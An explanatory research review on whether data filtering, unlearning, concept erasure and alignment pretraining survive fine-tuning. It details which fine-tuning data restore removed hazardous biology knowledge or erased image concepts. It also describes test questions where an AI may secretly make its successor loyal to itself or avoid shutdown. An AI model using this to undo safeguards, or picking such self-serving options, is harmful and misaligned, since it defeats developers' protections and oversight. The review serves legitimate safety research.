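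The slowdown describes the model before anyone fine-tunes it, so it doesn't measure durability. To measure that, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to reach that point as the model treated with RMU. The model trained with masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with document filtering only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues had found a much larger advantage for filtering, probably because they deliberately removed too much, while Rathi and Radford set their filter to balance removing too much against removing too little.

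Whichever method the researchers used, larger models also needed less fine-tuning, in proportion to their pretraining, to undo the limits. By this measure, RMU's durability fell fastest, so filtering's relative advantage grew with model size even though filtering also became less durable.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering makes a model harder to control, since a model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject may not recognise a question it should refuse. They took their largest models, which they had already trained to chat, and fine-tuned them to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. They then tested the models on new examples of both.

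The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal makes the task easier because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This fits their finding that filtered models could tell medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse questions on a whole subject, but would find it harder to teach it to refuse questions on only part of it.

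### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford added random errors to their labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this also made the models worse at other subjects.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a method that depends less on complete labels. The model trains on everything, but the developer reserves some of its weights for the unwanted subject and deletes them afterwards. In the simplest version, a text x labelled as part of the forget set changes only the reserved weights:

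Δθ_reserved = −η ∇ℓ(x), Δθ_other = 0,

where η is the learning rate and ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the reserved weights.

Unlabelled texts can still change all the weights, but the method helps with them through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once part of the network specialises in a subject, it also learns related material that nobody labelled. In one experiment, they confined what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single dimension of its activations. Afterwards, that dimension was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not singled out.

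They tested removal on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The forget set was the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the total. When only some of these stories had labels, deleting the reserved weights removed the subject more effectively than filtering out the labelled stories. They also applied the method to a model with 700 million parameters.

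Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* and measured how much unlabelled material leaks into the rest of the model. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, reserved some weights for Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, although it had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but commercial models are far larger.

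The team then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with a model treated with RMU and with two models trained on filtered data, one without biology articles and the other also without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Fine-tuning on biology articles brought the RMU model back to the unfiltered model's level after 13 million tokens. The model with the deleted weights took 92 million, the same as the strictly filtered model, and the more lightly filtered model took 85 million.

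Deleting weights preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than strict filtering did, but the method slowed learning overall, equivalent to wasting 5 or 6 per cent of the training compute. This general weakness may also explain some of the method's durability. When Shilov and colleagues weakened the lightly filtered model similarly by stopping its pretraining early, the two models' results converged later in fine-tuning.

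Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each restricted subject its own small module in every layer. Their main model had 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A company could switch off the virology modules for the public and leave them on for approved laboratories. The team compared five versions with different modules switched on. Filtering required a separate training run for each version, while the modular method needed only one run and about a fifth as much training in total.

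When the labels were complete, the modular models performed much like models trained on filtered data at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They also resisted fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the removed subjects roughly as well as the filtered models did. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method applied after training. Training the base model without the restricted subjects and then adding a separate LoRA for each subject is a simpler design, and it did equally well in these tests.

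The modular method had a clear advantage when the researchers labelled only half the data. They scored each model by dividing its effective compute on the removed subjects by that of the unfiltered model, so a lower score meant better removal. The modular model scored 0.60, while filtering and the LoRA design both scored 0.85. But a score of 0.60 means that the model predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60 per cent of the way through training. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning or other post-training would weaken the separation between modules.

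### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

A developer who has already trained a model on unwanted material can still start fresh with new weights. In the Korean experiment described earlier, the model that started from random weights had no head start in learning Korean. However, it had been trained to copy a model that never saw Korean, and a developer who already had such a model would have no need to copy it.

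Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a model that had learned Korean and then unlearned it. They trained a fresh model to copy its outputs, a process called distillation. The fresh model learned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned one relearned it, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. An unlearned model's outputs contain little information about the suppressed subject, so a model trained only on those outputs is unlikely to learn much about it.

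The quality of the first model affects how durable the fresh model is. In another test, the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. After RMU, the model solved only 62 per cent of the addition and subtraction problems, and the fresh model trained on its outputs was less durable than those trained on the outputs of better unlearned models.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so the team also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It partly damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation. The damaged weights are

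θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise, and α sets the amount of damage. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight keeps 40 per cent of its value and gains a little noise. More damage makes the unlearning more durable but takes more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as perfect filtering for 60 to 80 per cent of the compute, and the researchers had to label only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

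Those results come from small models that learned Korean or arithmetic. The team also tried UNDO on Gemma 2, a publicly available model with two billion parameters, using the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. UNDO made unlearning more durable, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88 per cent on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between durability and general knowledge. The researchers think they did too little distillation to repair the model, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as its original pretraining. Developers who already distil large models into smaller ones could add an unlearning step first with little extra computation.

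### Suppressing a subject while the model learns

Filtering removes examples of a subject but doesn't train the model to be bad at it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to train models to be bad at biology by adding papers rewritten with false information to the last phase of training. They found no convincing benefit, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

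Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with gradient ascent, even though it usually wrecks a finished model. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then used the most medical quarter of what they had removed for suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting this text. In its simplest form, the step is

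θ ← θ + cη ∇ℓ(medical text),

where η is the current learning rate and c sets the strength of the suppression. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that this works because ordinary pretraining continues between the suppression steps and maintains useful predictions on other subjects.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles each model needed in fine-tuning before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

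| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the smallest model about three times as durable as filtering alone did, and the largest about twenty times as durable. It barely harmed general prediction, though it reduced the largest model's performance on biology questions somewhat more than document filtering did. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and used weaker suppression and stronger token filtering at the largest size, so the exact trend with model size is uncertain.

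Fine-tuning undid every method with little data. Reversing suppression in the largest model took two million tokens, or 0.01 per cent of its pretraining data. Filtering alone lasted for only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, although O'Brien's filtered models had withstood 305 million.

Much of this difference probably comes from how the experiments define recovery. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models had to predict medical journal articles as well as a model trained on educational web pages, and they may have done so largely by learning how journal articles are written. O'Brien's models had to answer questions correctly. Shilov's models had to match a model that had already trained on about 137 million tokens of biology articles from the same encyclopedia, which helps explain why they needed 85 million or more. Comparing methods within one experiment is therefore more informative than the token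 counts themselves.

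## Does ordinary fine-tuning undo a change, or only training aimed at it?

In experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data has undone the effects of many unlearning methods and many edits to image generators, although a few methods held up well. The outcome depends largely on how closely the new data resemble what the developer removed. For text, similar sentence structure can matter more than similar subject matter. A safeguard that only targeted fine-tuning can erase still protects most users, but if ordinary fine-tuning erases it, every company that adapts the model loses it, probably without noticing.

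### Unrelated text

Unlearning has sometimes survived fine-tuning on unrelated text. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used variants of RMU to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr, a language model with seven billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on 5 to 1,000 samples. The knowledge returned after fine-tuning on texts from the forget set or on harmless texts from the same fields, but not after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles.

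However, the Wikipedia test was easy to pass. The researchers had drawn their retain set from the same collection of articles, so unlearning had already trained the model to process such text as it did before, and more training on it was unlikely to change the model much. The test was also short, with a thousand samples of at most 1,024 tokens, each seen three times, for a total of at most about three million tokens. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking, a relative of RMU, quickly stopped working, while the protection in their filtered models lasted.

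Yoon and colleagues used gradient ascent or NPO to make a Llama model unlearn trivia and fan discussions about Harry Potter. They then fine-tuned it on 20 paragraphs of *Lorem ipsum*, scrambled Latin filler text with no subject. Its answers came to resemble the original model's about as closely as they did after fine-tuning on passages about Harry Potter.

This is weaker evidence of recovered knowledge than it seems. The researchers measured overlap in wording, which can rise when a model damaged by unlearning regains the ability to write normal English, even if it doesn't regain the facts. There is also no copy of Llama trained without text about Harry Potter to use as a control. But the result suggests that some methods leave a model in a state that almost any further training will disturb.

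### Unrelated pictures

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written prompt. Developers use "concept erasure", the counterpart of unlearning for image models, to stop these generators from drawing particular people, objects or kinds of image.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested whether erasure survives fine-tuning unrelated to the erased concept. They erased guns or nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned the model for 200 steps on four photographs of a dog using DreamBooth, a common way to teach an image generator one new subject. The table gives the percentage of test prompts that still produced the erased concept.

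| Method | Guns: before fine-tuning | Guns: after | Nudity: before fine-tuning | Nudity: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 | 24 | 44 | 50 |
| UCE | 8 | 10 | 28 | 54 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 | 14 | 2 | 30 |
| ResAlign | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| SHACE | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

ESD retrains the model to treat a prompt for the concept like an empty prompt. UCE calculates a direct edit to the weights that connect words to the picture, and Co-Erasing learns from example pictures as well as text. ResAlign and SHACE, the method Li and colleagues propose, are designed to withstand later fine-tuning.

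Photographs of a dog can't teach a model to draw guns, so any ability to draw them that came back must have been in the weights already. The size of the effect is less certain, because the gun scores in the table are all multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests only about 50 prompts. UCE's rise from 8 to 10 per cent may therefore be a single picture. The effect also depends on the fine-tuning method, since ESD's rate for guns reached 24 per cent with DreamBooth but only 6 per cent with LoRA.

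Some attention heads hardly change when people fine-tune a generator, but if erasure has altered them, later training tends to bring their outputs back towards the original. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads untouched during erasure and makes its changes elsewhere. When the team erased guns without protecting any heads, the rate rose from 0 to 34 per cent after fine-tuning on the dog photographs. With SHACE, it rose from 0 to 6 per cent.

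Protecting some heads clearly helped, but it is less clear that they had to be the stable ones. Fine-tuning raised the rate from 2 to 4 per cent with 30 random heads protected, and from 0 to 4 per cent with the 30 least stable protected. Protecting the stable heads worked better against prompts optimised to get round the erasure. The rate for those prompts rose from 10 to 16 per cent, compared with 34 to 42 per cent for random heads, though most of that difference existed before fine-tuning.

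### Debiasing and factual edits after a change of style

A company might also fine-tune an image generator to draw in its house style. He, Liu and colleagues tested whether earlier edits survive this in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025). They used UCE to debias Stable Diffusion 1.4, so that a prompt such as "CEO" would produce men and women about equally often. They then fine-tuned the edited model either on 1,220 pictures from the anime series *Naruto* or, using DreamBooth, on photographs of objects and pets. For comparison, they gave unedited copies the same training.

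The table shows the average gender score over six occupations, with 30 pictures per occupation. DoRA is a variant of LoRA. The last column shows the difference between the columns before it.

| Fine-tuning | Not debiased | Debiased | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Full | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| DoRA | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| LoRA | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| DreamBooth | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

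In He et al.'s matched figures, about three quarters of the gap survived full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with LoRA. The paper still concludes that every kind of fine-tuning degraded the debiasing, because it measures how far the debiased model's score moved in either direction. Its worst case is teachers under LoRA, whose score fell from 0.53 to 0.24, although the paper defines a lower score as fairer.

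That definition is doubtful because it makes 0 the score for perfect balance, yet the debiased scores cluster around 0.5, as they would if the score were one gender's share of the pictures. If 0.5 means balance, the debiased model was on average 0.05 away from it before fine-tuning and 0.10 to 0.14 away afterwards. The models without debiasing were 0.21 to 0.29 away after the same training. A single score can easily be off by 0.1 because there were only 30 pictures per occupation, but much of the debiasing lasted whether 0 or 0.5 means balance.

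He and colleagues also tested factual edits made with ReFACT, a method that changes what a word or title refers to. For example, one edit makes a prompt for the president of the United States produce an image of Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden. Across 90 such edits on two versions of Stable Diffusion, fine-tuning made the edits work less often, carry over less well to reworded prompts and affect images for unrelated prompts more.

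The researchers found UCE's edits more robust than ReFACT's, but the comparison was uneven. When they used LoRA and DoRA, they trained only the text encoder, the part of the generator that processes the prompt. ReFACT edits the text encoder, while UCE edits the network that generates the image, so LoRA and DoRA never altered the weights that UCE had changed.

The team also used UCE to remove unsafe content from Stable Diffusion and from FLUX, a newer family of generators, and report that edits of all kinds generally did not last. Debiasing seems to have survived better than the removal of unsafe images. After UCE, most of the gender gap between edited and unedited models remained, whereas in Li and colleagues' test the rate of nudity nearly doubled. This ranking is tentative because the two experiments used different measures and different fine-tuning data.

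### Harmless text that resembles the removed text

Fine-tuning data are often closer to the removed material than dog photographs are to guns. For instance, a customer-service model is trained on thousands of questions and answers, and its developer may well have used the same format to unlearn something. Using a benchmark called BLUR, Hu and colleagues concluded that forgotten material returns more readily when the new data share its subject. Yoon and colleagues found two flaws in the comparison. The datasets on closer subjects were sometimes larger, so models trained on them for more steps, and BLUR measured recovery at only one point, although recovery rose and fell during training. When Yoon's team trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and compared the highest recovery from each, most of the advantage of a shared subject disappeared.

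They then tested the effects of subject and sentence structure separately, using TOFU, a dataset about 200 invented authors. A Llama model with seven billion parameters learned about all 200 and then unlearned ten. The test was whether it could still give an author's full name from details such as a birth date and a birthplace of Kuwait City. One fine-tuning dataset contained questions about other facts, such as genres and prizes, for the same ten authors. The other contained questions worded like the test questions, but about authors the model was meant to remember.

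To check that the datasets differed in structure, the team counted the single-character changes d needed to turn one sentence into another and calculated

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence).

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the dataset about other authors and 0.23 for the one about the same authors. The table shows the percentage of forgotten names that each model produced after fine-tuning. The control is a model that never saw the ten authors.

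| Steps of fine-tuning | 11 | 23 | 35 | 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model, same authors but different questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlearned model, different authors but the same kind of question | 20 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Control, either dataset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ten forgotten authors, each figure probably rests on about ten questions, which is too few to distinguish 70 from 80 but enough to trust the difference between 0 and 80. The control shows that the new data did not reveal the names.

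The researchers think the unlearning had mainly suppressed the form of the answer. Nearly all the answers began with a phrase like "The full name of the author is", and training against them reduced the probability of those shared words more than that of the names that followed. When the team supplied the opening words, the unlearned model completed about 90 per cent of the answers with the correct name. Fine-tuning on similar questions restored the opening words, and the model then gave the names again. This is much like the wrapper that Jain and colleagues found around their models' concealed abilities.

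If this explanation is right, varying the wording should make unlearning last longer. Yoon and colleagues had another language model rewrite the forget-set questions in many styles, then repeated the unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning, none of the names came back during fine-tuning, and supplying the opening words no longer helped recover them. The model also stayed more useful, because it needed fewer steps to forget. Its average score on the authors it was meant to remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after ordinary unlearning.

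The low score of 0.16 shows that ordinary unlearning had badly damaged the model's ability to answer questions about any of the authors, so the fine-tuning was partly repairing that damage. This repair could not have supplied the forgotten names, but it may explain why they reappeared so quickly.

Structure and meaning are also hard to separate in these datasets, because questions that look alike ask for the same kind of fact. The model may therefore have recovered a general tendency to name authors. To partly address this, the team had Zephyr unlearn a set of scientific papers, including a review of an enzyme that regulates blood pressure. They then fine-tuned it on sentences from the review in which they had replaced the key terms with nonsense, so that the enzyme belonged to a "family of stalactites". After about 24 steps, the model answered questions about the enzyme almost as well as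 the original had. Fine-tuning on questions and answers in the test's format helped much less. But the nonsense sentences still contained the enzyme's name, so they kept some connection to their subject.

For knowledge from pretraining, the best evidence is another experiment with Harry Potter. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on passages about the character restored little of its knowledge, even though the passages contained answers to five of the ten test questions. Fine-tuning it on questions in the same style about Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes raised its score a lot, sometimes above its level before unlearning. Recovered knowledge can't explain a score above the original, so some of the gain must have come from practice at answering questions.

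These findings are compatible with the Wikipedia result. Dang and colleagues' forget set consisted of scientific papers and pages of computer code, and encyclopedia articles differ from these in both subject and form. The biology papers that did restore the knowledge were similar to the forget set in both, so we can't tell from the experiment which similarity mattered. The studies also used different unlearning methods. Yoon's team used gradient ascent and NPO, which can suppress only a particular phrasing of the knowledge. In Singh and colleagues' tests, training on general-knowledge questions restored far more unlearned knowledge after gradient difference than after RMU.

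LoRA may undo unlearning faster than full fine-tuning does, although it trains far fewer parameters. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, it more quickly brought back names the model had been trained to forget. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests without removing what it knows.

### Pictures of other celebrities

Image generators give an even clearer example of related but harmless data undoing a change. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. They did the same with everyday objects and with unsafe content, each time fine-tuning on a random selection of other concepts from the same domain. The table shows the percentage of the time that the generator produced the erased concepts before and after fine-tuning,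 for four of the seven erasure methods they tested.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Photographs of other actors don't show what an erased actor looks like, so the erased faces must have survived in the weights. Very little training was enough to bring them back. In a smaller test, where MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures were enough. Some erased objects also appeared in response to prompts for something else. After fine-tuning, one generator that had lost the ability to draw cars drew one when prompted for an airplane.

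UCE did far better than the other methods on celebrities, and both UCE and MACE held up on objects. UCE's steady figure for unsafe content means little, because 65 per cent of the test pictures were unsafe before any fine-tuning, leaving little erasure to undo. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE suits concepts tied to particular words, such as a person's name, which it can redirect to something general like "a celebrity", whereas unsafe content is more abstract. This would also explain why UCE held for guns but failed for nudity in Li and colleagues' tests, where many of the nudity prompts described paintings or goddesses without asking for nudity directly.

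The team also used a simple linear model to explain why concepts return. Suppose that erasure has set to zero every weight that responds to a set of directions C, which represent the erased concept. Fine-tuning pushes the weights along another set of directions, S. If the two sets overlap by an amount γ, then the weights in C must change by at least

2 √(1 − α) √γ / (αλ + 1 − α),

where α is the share of the original picture that remains after the generator's training adds noise, and λ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures within C. A small λ makes the change larger, so even a slight overlap can matter if the new pictures vary little in the directions of the erased concept.

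This argument is the counterpart of Salman and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning doesn't change any pattern at right angles to all of its data, but it proves less than the team claims. The paper defines γ as the smallest overlap between S and C, so if fine-tuning includes even one direction that doesn't overlap with the erased concept, γ is zero and the formula guarantees nothing. The formula also shows only that the weights in C will change, not that they will return to their earlier values. The measured results are much better evidence than the theory.

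### Training on the removed content itself

Fine-tuning on the removed content is the hardest test, and few methods pass it. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, found that concepts erased with UCE and ESD often returned in convincing detail after light fine-tuning on those concepts. Li and colleagues accept that no weight-based erasure method, including their own, can generally prevent this.

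For language models, the most informative results come from Dang and colleagues, whose main interest was in what unlearning can add to a model. Researchers can steer a language model by adding a direction v to its hidden states as it runs, for example one associated with truthful answers. Dang's team built this steering into the weights. For texts in the forget set, they trained the hidden state h to match

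h₀ + c·v,

where h₀ is the original hidden state and c sets the strength of the push. The model lost the hazardous knowledge and also took on some of the chosen trait. With a truthfulness direction, another seven-billion-parameter model, Mistral, went from 28.2 to 34.1 per cent on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. With a random direction it scored 28.6. A direction chosen to reduce stereotypes cut the share of stereotyped answers from 60.8 to 36.6 per cent, although a random direction alone had cut it to 46.8.

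To test whether the unlearning lasted, the team fine-tuned the unlearned Zephyr models on five texts from the biology forget set. Before unlearning, Zephyr had scored 63.9 per cent on hazardous biology and 58.4 per cent on general knowledge.

| Direction built in | Hazardous biology: before | Hazardous biology: after | General knowledge: before | General knowledge: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8 | 59.0 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
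| Refusal | 26.2 | 44.8 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| Positive sentiment | 26.5 | 29.1 | 54.8 | 56.3 |
| Truthfulness | 29.7 | 25.3 | 54.9 | 47.4 |

The truthfulness model appears to have resisted best, but its general knowledge fell by 7.5 points, so the fine-tuning may simply have damaged the model. The sentiment model is better evidence of resistance, since it stayed near chance on hazardous biology without losing general knowledge. But five texts are very few, and the team reports that a small number of samples from the forget set can fully restore the knowledge.

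The figures cover only knowledge, not whether the models stayed more truthful or more positive, so they leave open whether steering built into the weights lasts. To use such steering for debiasing, a developer would need to repeat the bias test after fine-tuning, using a model with a random direction built into its weights as a control.

After fine-tuning on five texts about cybersecurity, the model with the random direction scored 58.1 per cent on hazardous biology, up from 26.8. The model can't have learned biology from those texts. The developers had used the same random direction to remove both subjects, and the fine-tuning seems to have switched off a single mechanism that was hiding both. Someone who fine-tunes a model on one restricted subject for a good reason could therefore unintentionally restore another.

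### An experiment that would settle the question

No experiment has yet varied the subject, form and amount of fine-tuning separately while including a control model that was never trained on the removed material. An experimenter could start with O'Brien and colleagues' models, applying several unlearning methods to the unfiltered model and using a filtered one as the control.

Every model would then receive the same fine-tuning on five kinds of text. One would be the removed material itself, and the other four would cover each combination of matching or differing from it in subject and form. The unrelated texts should include data that customers use, such as contracts or support conversations, and should not come from the retain set. The experimenter would run both LoRA and full fine-tuning, repeat each run several times, and train for as long as a commercial customer would. The tests would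 ask, in several wordings, for facts that no one could infer from the new data, and would require both written and multiple-choice answers.

If an unlearned model regained the removed facts after fine-tuning on contracts, and the filtered model did not learn them, ordinary fine-tuning would be enough to undo that unlearning method. If it regained them only after fine-tuning on the removed material, and no faster than the filtered model learned them, only people who set out to reverse the unlearning would undo it, and they would need as long as they would with a filtered model. If the result fell between these two, developers would learn which kinds of customer data they need to test before release.

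## Do knowledge and dispositions last differently?

Most of the evidence for filtering pretraining data concerns knowledge, such as facts about viruses. Developers also want a model to keep good dispositions, such as being polite, refusing harmful requests and not deceiving people. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models withstood fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text, but they suspect that filtering can't protect dispositions in the same way.

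The evidence mostly supports the claim about filtering, but it doesn't show that all changes to dispositions are fragile. In the largest experiment, pretraining on text about well-behaved AI systems changed how models behaved, and most of the change lasted through post-training and a long run of ordinary fine-tuning. However, it didn't protect the models against fine-tuning on bad advice.

### Why facts and tendencies might differ

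The hypothesis came from conflicting results. O'Brien's filter had worked well, yet two studies of toxic and harmful text had found that filtering could make models less safe. Those studies suggested that a model needs to know what bad behavior looks like to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this holds for dispositions but not for knowledge. A model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it, but it can be rude or try to help with a crime without any precise knowledge.

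A rough count of information makes the idea plausible. Picking the right answer to a four-option question takes two bits, so a thousand unrelated questions take about 2,000 bits, which have to come from the weights or from new data. Choosing whether to refuse or comply takes only one bit, so a model that can already write both kinds of answer may need only a few examples to switch. Real dispositions are more complicated, because a model also has to judge which requests are harmful.

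### Removing harmful text

The evidence on refusals comes from *Safety Pretraining*, in which Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of a web collection. They scored each text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then trained one model on everything and another only on texts that scored 0. For further versions, they had a language model rewrite texts that scored 1 to 3 to explain the harm. A page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the worst texts into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into short "moral education" articles about why such requests are wrong.

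Every model then received instruction tuning that included examples of refusals. After this, the models complied with almost no harmful requests, whether or not their pretraining had included the safety data. The team next fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

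| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6 |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1 |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0 |

Filtering alone did not help, and may have hurt. Chance differences between training runs could explain some of the five-point rise, and filtering also removed a good deal of ordinary information. The fall from 43.8 to 20.0 is stronger evidence. The most resistant models were trained on text that described harmful behavior together with reasons to avoid it.

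The stage of training mattered too. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker into harmful passages during pretraining, then had the finished model avoid continuations likely to lead to the marker. This cut the success rate after mathematics fine-tuning to about 8 per cent. When they introduced the marker only in instruction tuning, the rate was about 30 per cent.

These results come from ordinary fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues tried targeted fine-tuning on several of Maini's filtered models, the models did not consistently resist it better than unfiltered ones. However, removing knowledge of a topic doesn't always make it harder to teach a model to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford's model trained with medical tokens removed learned to refuse health questions better than their unfiltered model did.

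### Adding toxic text to make toxicity easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

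max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with another. If toxicity overlaps heavily with something useful, suppressing one damages the other. In a tiny network with four dimensions and twelve patterns to represent, a rare pattern became less entangled as the team added more examples of it.

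They then trained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a varying amount from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one whose training data was 10 per cent 4chan text. Scores measure the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100, so lower is better.

| Correction | Clean text | 10% from 4chan |
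|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering of the activations | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuning on sample answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained with toxic data started out worse than the clean model but ended up better with every correction, though by less than two points with sample answers. Above 10 per cent toxic data, its advantage under steering shrank. Strong steering lowered its score to 2.6, compared with 19.8 for the clean model, but also damaged its general predictions more.

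Li and colleagues measured how easily developers can correct a model, not how long the correction lasts. Prompts and steering leave the weights unchanged, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those corrections, and it would then score 49.5 instead of 41.4. Adding toxic data may therefore suit a company that keeps control of its model but not one that releases the weights. The two kinds of fine-tuning change the weights, so a useful next step would be to fine-tune those models again on unrelated data and see which stays less toxic.

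*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that continued training on non-toxic text made models less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but that prompts could still lead them to write it. The paper raises the possibility that models never fully forget toxic pretraining data.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

If filtering does little for dispositions, developers can instead add examples of the behavior they want. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They suspected that news, fiction and research give a model expectations about how AI systems behave, and that the model acts on those expectations when told it is an AI.

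To measure this, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and must choose between giving it the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misaligned option always has some appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

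The researchers generated synthetic documents from 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and podcasts. For each question, they produced an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the good choice, and about as many in which it makes the bad one. The documents included news articles, research papers and stories, and made up about 1 per cent of the training data for the models trained on them. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents from them.

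One model was trained on the ordinary web collection and another on a version with most discussion of AI filtered out. The rest were trained on the ordinary collection plus synthetic documents. Some of these received the documents throughout training, some only in midtraining, and some only in a further billion tokens at the end. All the models then got the same post-training, which used about 4 billion tokens of sample conversations and then preference pairs. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions. "Neutral prompt" tells the finished model that it is an AI assistant, and "HHH prompt" adds that it is helpful, honest and harmless.

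| Training data | Base model | Post-trained, neutral prompt | Post-trained, HHH prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 30.9 | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6.0 | 20.2 | 13.8 |
| Good examples at the end only | 0.9 | 14.4 | 9.4 |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
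| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67.2 | 46.8 | 42.3 |
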